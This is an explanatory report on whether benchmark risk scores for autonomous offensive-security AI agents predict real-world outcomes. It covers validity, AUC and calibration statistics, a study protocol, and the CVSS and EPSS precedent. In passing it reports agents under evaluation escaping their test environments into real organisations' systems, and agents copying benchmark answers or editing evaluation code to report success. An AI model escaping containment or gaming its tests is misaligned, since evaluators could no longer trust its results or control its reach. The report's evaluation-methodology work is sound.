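# Validating benchmark risk scores for autonomous offensive-security agents against real-world outcomes

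## What the scores measure and what could test them

An offensive-security agent is an AI model that uses software tools, over many steps, to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Security firms run these agents in penetration tests, where an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Criminals and state hackers can run the same kind of agent without permission. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory, time limits and retry rules that let the model take actions as well as answer questions.

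AI laboratories and government institutes test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of hacking tasks with automatic scoring. They use the results to judge how dangerous a model is and who may have access to it. This assumes that an agent configuration with a higher score would also succeed more often, and do more damage, outside the benchmark. Very little published work tests this assumption.

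### One run, from instruction to score

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a run works. The benchmark's software starts one or more isolated machines, at least one of which has a publicly catalogued vulnerability, and instructs the agent. The model reads the current state, plans an action and issues a command. The harness executes the command and returns the output. A memory module stores the exchange, and a separate language model condenses the log to fit the main model's context window. This cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal, declares itself done, or hits a limit of 80 steps on a single-machine task or 150 on anything larger.

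The agent has to find a "flag", a unique string that it can reach only by breaking in. It submits the string and a program checks it. Flags come from hacking competitions, and they also keep an agent from getting credit for a break-in it only hallucinated.

Liu and colleagues gave each model up to five independent attempts at a challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt produced the flag. They then combined four scenarios into one number:

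$$\text{score} = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D$$

Here $A$ counts solved challenges on a single vulnerable machine, $B$ those on networks that can mix vulnerable and patched machines, $C$ those where one machine gives access to the next, and $D$ those behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. The weights are a design choice, and other weights could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

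The counting rule matters at least as much. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) runs Cybench, a set of 39 competition puzzles, with three flag submissions allowed per run, and averages the results of three runs. If an agent has an independent 30% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, averaging gives it an expected score of 30% on that puzzle, while the best-of-five rule gives it a $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, chance of credit. A score therefore applies to one configuration (a model with a particular harness, budget and safeguard setting) and one counting rule, and a percentage reported with only the model's name omits most of this information.

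### Four kinds of benchmark

Capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles are the oldest kind of test. The agent gets a small, self-contained target and must find the weakness that leads to the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps its own suite, graded by difficulty. Digital Today reports that on the hardest set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% in April 2026 and Anthropic's Mythos 68.6%. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours. At this pace, puzzles soon become too easy to be useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on its CTF challenges between August and November 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF set as saturated.

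Other benchmarks test whether an agent can reproduce a known vulnerability in real software. In CyberGym, the model must write an input that triggers the flaw. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for authorised security work, and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Triggering a flaw may only crash the program, which falls far short of controlling it.

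ExploitGym tests the remaining step, from triggering a vulnerability to exploiting it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes 898 cases in which the agent receives a triggering input and must produce a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Published results for the earlier GPT-5.5 differ. Siddik lists 120 of the 898 cases solved, about 13%, while Machine Heart gives 25.95% for the same model and benchmark. A different harness, budget or selection of tasks could each explain the gap.

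ExploitBench, a smaller benchmark of the same kind, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, each flaw has 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. An agent that passes eight of them across five attempts gets 50% for that flaw, and an agent that runs arbitrary code even once gets 100%. Astra scored 100% overall, but OpenAI thinks prior exposure may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed with the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one from memory, and got full credit by using it. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the test with flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, gives a result of 39.0% for that version. The whole drop can't be attributed to memory,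 because OpenAI discusses the newer results as rates of arbitrary code execution, a stricter measure than the one with partial credit.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to get through a whole organisation's machines. AISI's newest is Zero Energy, a fictional research company with hardened systems and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the successful counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. These results are consistent, but they come from one network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

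Siddik warns against placing such figures on a common scale, since the tasks, harnesses and definitions of success all differ.

### From capability to risk

A capability score records how often, or how far, a configuration succeeds on benchmark tasks. For Siddik, to call a model cyber-capable is to make a claim about tasks, and the claim does not extend to anyone's intent, to deployment or to harm. A risk score is a claim about harm, so it needs more inputs. In the simplest form:

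$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times H$$

$N$ is the number of attacks that people attempt with the agent over some period, $p$ is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the average loss from a successful attack. A benchmark provides evidence only about $p$, and only for its own targets.

$N$ depends on who has access, what the safeguards stop, and who wants to attack. AISI disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy. Android Central reports that the version of Astra OpenAI released in September blocked exploit creation, with more capabilities to follow for trusted users. Ordinary customers therefore could not use the configuration that produced the alarming score. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, make this less reassuring. AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 of its narrower cyber tasks as the most cyber-capable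 models released four months earlier. If that lag is typical, restricting access to the best model only delays attackers' access to similar capabilities by months. Benchmarks contain no information about intent, such as how many people want to break into a hospital.

Outside the laboratory, $p$ depends on how exposed and how well defended the targets are. Liu and colleagues object that CTF puzzles work on a "presumption of guilt", meaning the agent knows in advance that the target is vulnerable. An attacker on a real network may spend days on machines that have no usable flaw. Zero Energy had no planted flaw, but it was simplified in other ways. It had automated endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that blocks or reports suspicious activity, but no security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a network and responds to intrusions. Its software patches predated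 September 2026. AISI, as Mathur quotes it, notes that a real attacker would also have to gain initial access and then "avoid or outpace any detection or security team".

As for $H$, Zero Energy counted a run as a success when the agent recovered one administrator's credential. The resulting loss depends on whose network the credential gives access to and what the intruder does next.

Because the terms multiply, a low score need not mean a low risk. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds its case on this point. The attacker it describes wants money and does not care which victim pays, so he can fail against almost all of them and still profit. An attempt is worth making whenever $p \times v > c$, where $p$ is the probability of success, $v$ the proceeds of a success and $c$ the cost of an attempt. If each attempt costs $168,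 the median model cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, then an attacker whose agent succeeds 1% of the time, and so would score 1% on a benchmark, breaks even when a success brings in $16,800. This calculation counts only the model's fees and ignores the attacker's other expenses and the consequences of getting caught.

Liu and colleagues instead concluded that current models did not yet pose a generalised threat, because the seven they tested struggled on multi-machine networks and never got past a firewall. That may have been right for the models of 2025, but they still inferred risk from capability without values for $N$ and $H$. OpenAI made a similar inference, from high capability to high risk, when it placed Astra at the Critical level of its risk framework, though it added expert assessments to the scores. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was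 more guarded about Zero Energy. Help Net Security quotes him as saying that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", but also that the test does not prove that a model can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### Four outcomes to check a score against

Expert ratings are the easiest check to run. Experienced practitioners review what an agent did and judge how hard, novel or dangerous it was. They can notice things that a captured flag does not show, such as an exploit that works only because the laboratory machine was unusual. But a rating is itself a prediction, and an expert who has already seen the benchmark result may just restate it.

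Operator performance is what people achieve with the agent's help. Researchers can give the same work to one group with the agent and another without it, then measure the difference, called uplift. This method covers the mixed human and machine work that fully automatic benchmarks leave out. AISI did not use it on Zero Energy. Its weakness is that volunteers in a lawful exercise may differ from criminals in skill, patience and what they stand to lose.

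SOC data are the records that defenders' systems keep of alerts, blocked actions, and how long it took to detect and stop an intrusion. They reflect the effect of the defence, which most scores omit. But they miss undetected intrusions, because these leave no alert to count. Outside a planned exercise, the logs also seldom show whether a person or a model was responsible for what happened on a machine.

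Mission results come closest to measuring harm. In an authorised penetration test, they are the weaknesses that the client confirms, and in a crime, they are the systems breached and the money lost. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) explains that flags are a weak substitute for these results even in authorised tests, because a tester on a real system must explore noisy targets, decide where to focus, and separate valid findings from dead ends. The problem is worse for criminal missions. Victims and AI companies report some of the attacks that succeeded or that they caught, but hardly anyone reports the attempts that failed, so there is no success rate to compare with a score.

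### How much the agent does alone

The same model can produce very different outcomes depending on how much of the work a person keeps. Autonomy runs through four levels:

1. **Advice only.** The person asks, the agent answers, and the person does everything. Multiple-choice tests of security knowledge bear on this level.
2. **Execution of human-chosen steps.** The person decides each step and the agent carries it out, for instance by writing a script or scanning a network.
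3. **Work with human checkpoints.** The agent plans and acts, and a person approves or redirects it at certain points.
4. **Work from a goal alone.** The agent receives an objective and decides the rest, as on Zero Energy.

Most of the benchmarks above test the fourth level, but most recorded attacks have been at lower levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis guided by over 100 experts, describes collaboration between humans and AI as the dominant pattern, in which people set the strategy, divide the operation into manageable pieces and step in when the model errs. Even in the most automated case it cites, where an attacker had a model do 80–90% of an intrusion, humans made the critical decisions. An agent that stalls on a trivial error when given only a goal scores zero, but a person at a checkpoint would fix the error in a minute,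 so the benchmark understates what an attacker could do with that agent.

### Why the question is open

Some of the clearest calls for evidence come from people who build benchmarks. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) combined five types of test, with over 10,000 items, hoping to measure skills that matter in security jobs. They concede that they cannot guarantee the tests do so. They write that validating this link requires longitudinal studies comparing agents' performance with practitioners' outcomes in real security operations, which they list as future work.

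In CAIBench, models' scores on one benchmark only loosely predicted their scores on another, so whether such scores predict field results needs to be demonstrated. Four models scored between 87% and 89% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, but 10%, 14%, 28% and 31% on Cybench, a hands-on test. The knowledge test barely separated the weakest hacker of the four from the strongest. The hands-on tests also ranked models differently, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 beating GPT-5 on Cybench by 46% to 28% but losing to it on the simulated networks by 50% to 60%. There were only ten networks, so the second gap is a single network, and the harness differed between the two tests. The models are also a year old, and Alias Robotics, the company behind CAIBench, entered models of its own.

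From a policy perspective, Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmarks can overstate ability when a model has seen the test material in training. Benchmarks can also understate risk when testers fail to draw out a model's abilities or the model fails at something a human partner would easily handle. Performance transfers poorly between settings. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school hacking competition but solved nothing in a professional one. Data on real attacks do not resolve this uncertainty, because a rise in incidents may reflect AI, better detection or something unrelated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, but Siddik's review discusses newer disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents under evaluation escaped their test environments and entered real organisations' systems.

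The mismatch between scores and events has more than one possible explanation. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) observes that leading models scored around 50% or below on benchmarks such as Cybench while attackers were frequently misusing AI with success, and infers that the benchmarks miss much of the complexity of real systems. That may be so, but attackers who retry with little effort and help the model past its mistakes would produce the same pattern even if the benchmarks were sound. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how many attempts the attackers made and how much of the work they did themselves, and incident reports rarely include either.

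*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop of security researchers, recommends treating agent benchmarks with the same suspicion as any other system with security claims. A natural way to do this is to test statistically whether benchmark scores are related to field outcomes, but no published study appears to have done so across a range of configurations. The closest studies compare a few agents with human professionals or report human pass rates for individual tasks. Liu and colleagues, for example, reported pass rates for 17 vulnerabilities, each of which between 30% and 86% of practitioners could exploit. To test the relationship, researchers would have to score many configurations, run the same ones on field missions with harness and budget unchanged, and count failures as well as successes.

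## How to test a score against outcomes

Long before AI benchmarks existed, psychologists studied whether people who score higher on hiring tests go on to do the job better. Their methods apply to hacking agents with few changes.

### Predictive, concurrent and construct validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a score, so a benchmark can be valid for tracking a developer's progress but not for predicting break-ins.

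Predictive validity is how strongly a score is linked to a later outcome. Suppose a laboratory scores several agent configurations in March and a security firm runs the same ones against client networks in June. If the higher scorers find more of the clients' weaknesses, the score has some predictive validity. Concurrent validity is the same kind of link when the score and the outcome are measured at about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker, but an official deciding whether to allow a release must rely on predictive validity because the outcome isn't yet known.

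Construct validity concerns what a score measures. A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as hacking ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats benchmarks as indicators of constructs, each with its own errors, such as a confusingly worded question. Two indicators of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and each should agree less with measures of something else (discriminant validity). The paper traces both ideas to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. CAIBench's convergent validity looked weak because its knowledge test barely separated models that differed widely on Cybench. A hacking benchmark would lack discriminant validity if its scores correlated as strongly with general programming ability as with other hacking tests.

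*Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds content validity, which is whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the thing measured. A benchmark that tests only exploit writing misses some of these parts, because an intruder also has to get in and stay unnoticed.

Researchers have to define a construct exactly before they can check construct validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses a sequence from Wallach and colleagues. Researchers start with a background concept, such as "dangerous at hacking", and turn it into a systematised concept, such as the chance that a configuration with no inside access takes over a 50-machine company network within two days. They design the instrument and collect measurements only after that. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks and concludes that many are "largely useless" because they lack evidence for construct validity.

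A score can predict outcomes well without measuring what its name suggests. A model's release date would probably predict success on missions, because newer models tend to be better, but it doesn't measure hacking skill. Such a predictor can fail without warning, for example when a developer releases a new model that is small and cheap. A benchmark could also measure exploit writing accurately but predict very little, if most real missions fail because defenders notice the intruder.

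### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose mission $i$ has an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and someone has converted the agent's benchmark score into a forecast probability of success, $p_i$. The forecasts can be good in two separate ways.

Discrimination is how well they rank successes above failures. To measure it, pick a threshold and count every mission with a forecast at or above it as a predicted success. The true positive rate is the share of actual successes that this rule catches, and the false positive rate is the share of actual failures that it flags by mistake. Plotting the first against the second for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) has a simple meaning:

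$$\text{AUC} = P(p_s > p_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_s = p_f)$$

Here $p_s$ is the forecast for a randomly chosen success and $p_f$ the forecast for a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration is how closely the forecasts match the rates that occur. Forecasts are calibrated if, for every value $q$,

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q$$

so that 80% of the missions with a forecast of 0.8 succeed. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts:

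$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. It depends on calibration and discrimination together.

An invented example shows that forecasts can rank missions usefully while greatly overstating their chance of success. Of 100 missions, 50 have a forecast of 0.8, and 20 of them succeed. The other 50 have a forecast of 0.3, and 5 of them succeed. Pairing each success with each failure gives $25 \times 75 = 1{,}875$ pairs. The success has the higher forecast in $20 \times 45 = 900$ pairs, and the forecasts tie in $20 \times 30 + 5 \times 45 = 825$. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is $(900 + 412.5)/1{,}875 = 0.70$, which many people would accept as a useful ranking.

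The benchmark does much worse on the Brier score. The first group contributes $20 \times 0.2^2 + 30 \times 0.8^2 = 20$ and the second $5 \times 0.7^2 + 45 \times 0.3^2 = 6.5$, so the score is $26.5/100 = 0.265$. Ignoring the benchmark and forecasting the base rate of 0.25 for every mission would give a better score, 0.1875.

| Forecasts | AUC | Brier score | Successes forecast (25 occurred) |
|---|---|---|---|
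| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.265 | 55 |
| 0.25 for every mission | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 25 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.165 | 25 |

Resetting the forecasts to the rates that occurred, 0.4 and 0.1, brings the Brier score down to 0.165 and leaves the ranking as it was. The reason is clearer after splitting the score into parts. With $n_k$ missions in group $k$, a forecast of $p_k$, an observed rate of $o_k$ and an overall rate of $\bar{o}$,

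$$\text{BS} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar{o})^2 + \bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})$$

For the original forecasts this is $0.1 - 0.0225 + 0.1875$. The 0.1 is the penalty for poor calibration, and the reset removes all of it. The 0.0225 is the credit for separating the two groups.

Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on the decision. An official who has time to examine only one of two models needs the scores to rank them correctly. An insurer estimating expected losses needs calibrated forecasts. If it used the original forecasts, it would expect more than twice the losses that occur.

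The values 0.4 and 0.1 come from the same missions they are used to predict, so 0.165 is a best case until new missions confirm it. With only 100 missions, a 95% interval for the AUC runs from about 0.60 to 0.80, even if the missions are all independent.

The AUC can also be fairly high when very few flagged missions succeed. At a threshold of 0.8, the forecasts in the example flag 80% of successes and 40% of failures, and 40% of the flagged missions succeed. If only 1% of all missions succeeded and the two flagging rates stayed the same, the AUC would still be 0.70, but only about 2% of flagged missions would succeed. Serious break-ins are rare compared with attempts, so a study of real attacks should report precision, the percentage of flagged missions that succeed, as well as the AUC.

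### A regression model with conditions

A single AUC averages over conditions that may matter a great deal. A regression can separate them. For run $r$ of configuration $c$ on mission $m$, let $Y_{cmr}$ be 1 if the run succeeds. Then

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{cmr}=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_S S_c + \beta_H H_c + \beta_M M_m + \beta_A A_{cm} + \beta_{SH} S_c H_c + \beta_{SM} S_c M_m + \beta_{SA} S_c A_{cm} + u_k + v_m$$

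The logit is the logarithm of the odds. $S_c$ is the benchmark score minus the average score. $H_c$, $M_m$ and $A_{cm}$ are the harness, mission type and autonomy level, each compared with a reference category such as "standard harness". The last two terms are random effects that account for differences specific to language model $k$ or to an individual mission.

| Term | What a clearly non-zero value would show |
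|---|---|
| $\beta_S$ | In the reference conditions, configurations with higher scores succeed more or less often |
| $\beta_H$ | At an average score, one harness does better on missions than another |
| $\beta_M$ | At an average score, one type of mission is easier than another |
| $\beta_A$ | At an average score, success changes with how much a person does |
| $\beta_{SH}$ | The score predicts better with some harnesses than with others |
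| $\beta_{SM}$ | The score predicts some types of mission better than others |
| $\beta_{SA}$ | The score predicts better at some autonomy levels than at others |
| Spread of $u_k$ | Models differ in the field in ways that the score misses |
| Spread of $v_m$ | Missions of the same type differ in difficulty |

If $\beta_S$ is 0.7 per ten points of score and the reference condition is an agent given only a goal, ten more points roughly double the odds of success ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$), which raises a 50% chance to 67%. If $\beta_{SA}$ is −0.5 for work with human checkpoints, the slope there is only 0.2, and the same ten points raise a 50% chance to 55%. This would mean that the score is informative about unattended agents but nearly useless for agents with a competent person at hand. The three interaction terms matter more for policy than the average slope because they show where a benchmark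 result stops applying.

The closest published statistical model to this one comes from a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). For the cybersecurity part, the researchers ran two AI models, "E" and "F", on Cybench and on Intercode, another set of hacking puzzles, usually with ten attempts per task. They analysed the runs with an AISI framework described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The best-fitting regression was hierarchical, with tasks nested inside benchmarks. It modelled the number of successes per task and allowed that number to vary more than it would if each attempt at a task were independent and had the same chance of success.

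Of the factors that Seah and colleagues varied, the choice of benchmark affected success the most. They also found an interaction between temperature and model. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's success but made no difference to Model F's, so an average effect of temperature would have been wrong for both. But the study measured success only on the benchmarks themselves, and two models are too few for a regression to test whether a benchmark score predicts anything else.

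### What can go wrong

The shortage of models is the hardest problem to fix. If a study of ten models finds a correlation of 0.6 between score and field success, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be absent or very strong. Thirty models would narrow the interval to between 0.31 and 0.79. Siddik cites AISI results on more than 30 frontier systems, but models from one developer share data and methods, so 30 releases provide less information than 30 independent cases. In the same results, success on apprentice-level tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% over two years. Anything else that rose over that period will correlate with the scores, even if it is unrelated to them. A fair test therefore has to check whether the score predicts field success better than the release date does.

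Once a benchmark is saturated, with every strong model scoring near 100%, it cannot rank those models, and the correlation between their scores and outcomes will be close to zero even if the benchmark separated weaker models perfectly. A perfect result on a small sample also leaves the true success rate uncertain. Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%.

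Repeated runs look like a cheap way to get more data. They do help with noise in the score. In the joint exercise, Model F had a mixture of successes and failures on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, so a single run per task would have been close to a lottery for many of them. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The mistake is to count the runs as independent. If $N$ missions each have $m$ runs, and the correlation between runs on the same mission is $\rho$, the effective sample size is

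$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Twenty missions with ten runs each give 200 runs, but with $\rho = 0.5$ they are equivalent to only about 36 independent runs. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is then 8.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 when treating the runs as independent. More runs of the same 20 missions could not raise the effective sample size above 40. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore this nesting gave biased estimates and could produce significant differences between models where none existed. Extra runs also don't address the shortage of models, since each configuration still has only one score.

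Some models were trained on the test problems, as OpenAI suspected of Astra on ExploitBench. If every model had the same exposure, the scores would be too high but the ranking might still be right. Uneven exposure is worse because it changes the ranking. Models can also find the answers during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that found the benchmark's dataset in a public repository and copied the answers, and others that changed the evaluation code to report success. In paired comparisons, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that shortcuts of this general kind inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can turn a complete failure into a perfect score. Scores can also be too low, because ambiguous instructions and rigid scoring can make a capable agent fail.

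Differences in target difficulty can reverse a comparison between agents. For example, agent A might succeed on 80% of easy targets and 40% of hard ones, while agent B succeeds on 70% and 20%. A is better on both, but if a firm sends A to 20 easy and 80 hard targets and B to 80 easy and 20 hard ones, A succeeds on 48% of its missions and B on 60%. A firm that reserves its best agent for the clients that are hardest to breach would produce this pattern. Evaluators can avoid the problem by assigning agents at random or by running all of them on identical copies of each network. Running them one after another on a live system is not equivalent, because the client may have fixed the weaknesses that the first agent found. Even then, evaluators need enough missions to distinguish the difficulty of a type of mission from the difficulty of one particular network. Generalizability theory treats this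 problem formally.

### A study protocol

A study that avoids most of these problems could go as follows.

1. Freeze the configurations. Write down the model version, harness code, prompts, time and token limits, retry rule and safeguard setting, and use the same ones for the benchmark and the missions. A provider can alter a hosted model without notice, so rerun a few benchmark tasks at the end to check for drift. Fix the containment as well, since agents under evaluation have already got out of their test environments.

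2. Record predictions beforehand. For each pairing of configuration and mission, lodge a success probability with an outside party before the first run, together with the definition of success and the formula that turned the scores into probabilities. Add forecasts from simple rivals, such as the base rate in earlier missions and the model's release date.

3. Sample the missions. Draw them at random from a list of authorised engagements, with a set number of each mission type, and keep the ones where there may be nothing to find. Then assign the configurations at random. Organisations that volunteer for such a study may be better defended than the rest, so record how they were protected.

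4. Blind the raters. Where success needs human judgement, remove the model's name and benchmark score from the transcript and have at least two people rate it separately. Otherwise the score can leak into the outcome that is supposed to test it.

5. Log the defenders' data. Collect alerts, blocked actions and response times, with clocks synchronised to the agent's own log. Matching the two logs reveals the actions that nobody detected. The analysts on duty should know as little about the timing as safety and consent permit.

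6. Test on later models. Fit the regression on models released before a cutoff date, publish the formula, and apply it unchanged to models that come out afterwards. Report every run, including crashes and refusals.

The last step is the most demanding because a formula with many terms can fit a dozen models well by chance but is unlikely to predict the next three that way. This step also matches the real decision, in which an institute has outcomes for older models and a score for a new one. However, testing twelve configurations on 40 missions would take 480 runs and still yield only twelve scores.

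### A precedent in vulnerability scoring

Security researchers have already tested another score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), against outcomes. CVSS rates the severity of a software vulnerability from 0 to 10 according to how an attacker can reach it and what damage exploiting it could do. Many organisations use CVSS to choose which vulnerabilities to fix, because they learn of far more than they can handle. There were 25,068 new ones in 2022, and firms close only about 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. CVSS was not designed to measure risk, but US government guidance told organisations to use it in setting priorities. Inferring risk from a severity rating is similar to inferring it from a benchmark score.

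*Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) tested that step with a method from medicine. A case-control study compares people who have a disease, called cases, with similar people who do not, and looks back to see whether a suspected cause, such as smoking, was more common among the cases. In an earlier version of the work, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), the cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had recorded being used in attacks. For comparison, Allodi and Massacci drew 400 random samples from the 49,599 vulnerabilities in the US national database, choosing entries with the same mix of impact ratings as the cases.

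In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 48 of the 960 vulnerabilities with a medium or high score (6 or above), or 5%, and 4 of the 289 with a low score, or 1.4%. Exploitation was over three times as common in the medium or high group, so the score carried some information, but 19 out of 20 medium or high scores were false alarms. Sensitivity (the share of exploited vulnerabilities that scored medium or high) was 92%, while specificity (the share of unexploited ones that scored low) was only 24%.

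The matching probably explains part of that low specificity. Impact is part of the CVSS score, so choosing controls with the same impact ratings as the cases makes their scores more alike. In the unmatched data, the test was better but still weak, with 44% specificity and 79% sensitivity. A much better sign of danger was a vulnerability's presence in the exploit kits that criminals sell to each other, where about 76% of entries also appeared in Symantec's records.

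The CVSS component meant to reflect how easy a vulnerability is to exploit was also saturated. It lay between 8 and 10 for nearly every vulnerability, so it could hardly distinguish between them. Bozorgi and colleagues had earlier found that this component did not match the existence of public exploit code. Allodi and Massacci point out that the problem could lie in either the component or the outcome measure, because researchers publish demonstration code for reasons of their own. Only 393 of the 1,277 exploited vulnerabilities had an entry in the public exploit database. Agent studies face the same ambiguity whenever a score does not match an outcome.

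Another response was to build a score that predicts the outcome directly. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a vulnerability within twelve months of its disclosure. Later versions forecast the next 30 days, which fits firms' monthly patching cycle. The third version, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), used 1,477 features of each vulnerability, including its age, its vendor and whether exploit code was public. The data contained 6.4 million observations of exploitation, covering 12,243 of the 192,035 published vulnerabilities. The final model was trained on data up to the end of October 2022 and forecast exploitation for 1 to 30 December, so its training data excluded the forecast period.

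Because exploitation is rare, Jacobs and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve instead of the ROC curve (recall is the true positive rate). The third version of EPSS scored 0.78, the second 0.43 and CVSS 0.05. A random ordering would score about 0.04, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited that month, so CVSS did barely better than chance. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the exploited vulnerabilities, but it would have required fixing 58% of all published vulnerabilities. Prioritizing by the third version of EPSS would have reached the same coverage by fixing 7%.

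EPSS was also well calibrated, with forecasts close to observed rates across the range. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call very low, but forecasting 4% for every vulnerability would already score about 0.04 because most are not exploited in a given month. EPSS cut that error by roughly 60%, which is impressive, but less so than the score alone suggests.

The current version, EPSS V5, covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities and was planned for release on 15 June 2026, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, the company that produces the scores. By the company's own figures, V5 scored 0.633 on data from 4 May and its predecessor scored 0.514, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025. Both scores are lower than the 0.78 of 2022, but this doesn't mean that EPSS has got worse, because both the vulnerabilities and the share exploited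 have changed.

The weakest part of EPSS is its ground truth. The 2023 labels came from intrusion sensors and decoy systems run by four organisations, and Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge their limits. A label records any attempt at exploitation, even if it failed or the target did not have the vulnerability. Most sensors detect only attacks that match an existing signature, and they mainly monitor the public edge of networks, so they tend to miss attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. They also cannot distinguish criminals from researchers running scans. Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers account for little of the activity, but they have no reliable way to estimate how much. Symantec's data had a related gap, since attacks aimed at one specific company seldom reach a general antivirus product.

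Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST, the association of incident-response teams behind EPSS, publishes the scores and the general method but not the data, model or code. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, reviewed the system in 2022 and had to correct its post because it had named the wrong data supplier. Even the number of exploited vulnerabilities is uncertain. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, counted around 12,000 a month, but a random-guess score of 0.025 on 318,000 vulnerabilities implies about 8,000, if the measure is again the area under the precision-recall curve. The sensors or the definition may have changed between the two figures.

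For agents, the outcome label is the more serious obstacle to copying EPSS. EPSS forecasts whether anyone will try to exploit a vulnerability, while a benchmark score is meant to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. Sensors that log attempts without their results cannot test that estimate. EPSS could also be trained on thousands of exploited vulnerabilities, whereas an agent study would have a few dozen models.

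## Experiments that change the harness, budget or safeguards

In some experiments, researchers keep the language model the same but change the number of attempts, the prompts, the budget or the type of account used to access it. Some of these changes move a score by more than the gaps between rival models, so a field test of benchmark scores has to keep the configuration fixed.

### Five ways to improve the same agent

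Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could improve a freely available model with very little computing power. The attacker may alter the model, rewrite the harness and retry, but has a fixed compute budget and no help from stronger models, experts or worked solutions. Every improvement therefore has to come from running the agent and seeing whether it succeeded. These limits make the result easier to interpret, because with expert hints it would be hard to tell how much of the danger came from the model. They also follow the debate over SB-1047, a vetoed California bill that would have applied the same rules to modified versions of a model as to the original, up to a compute threshold.

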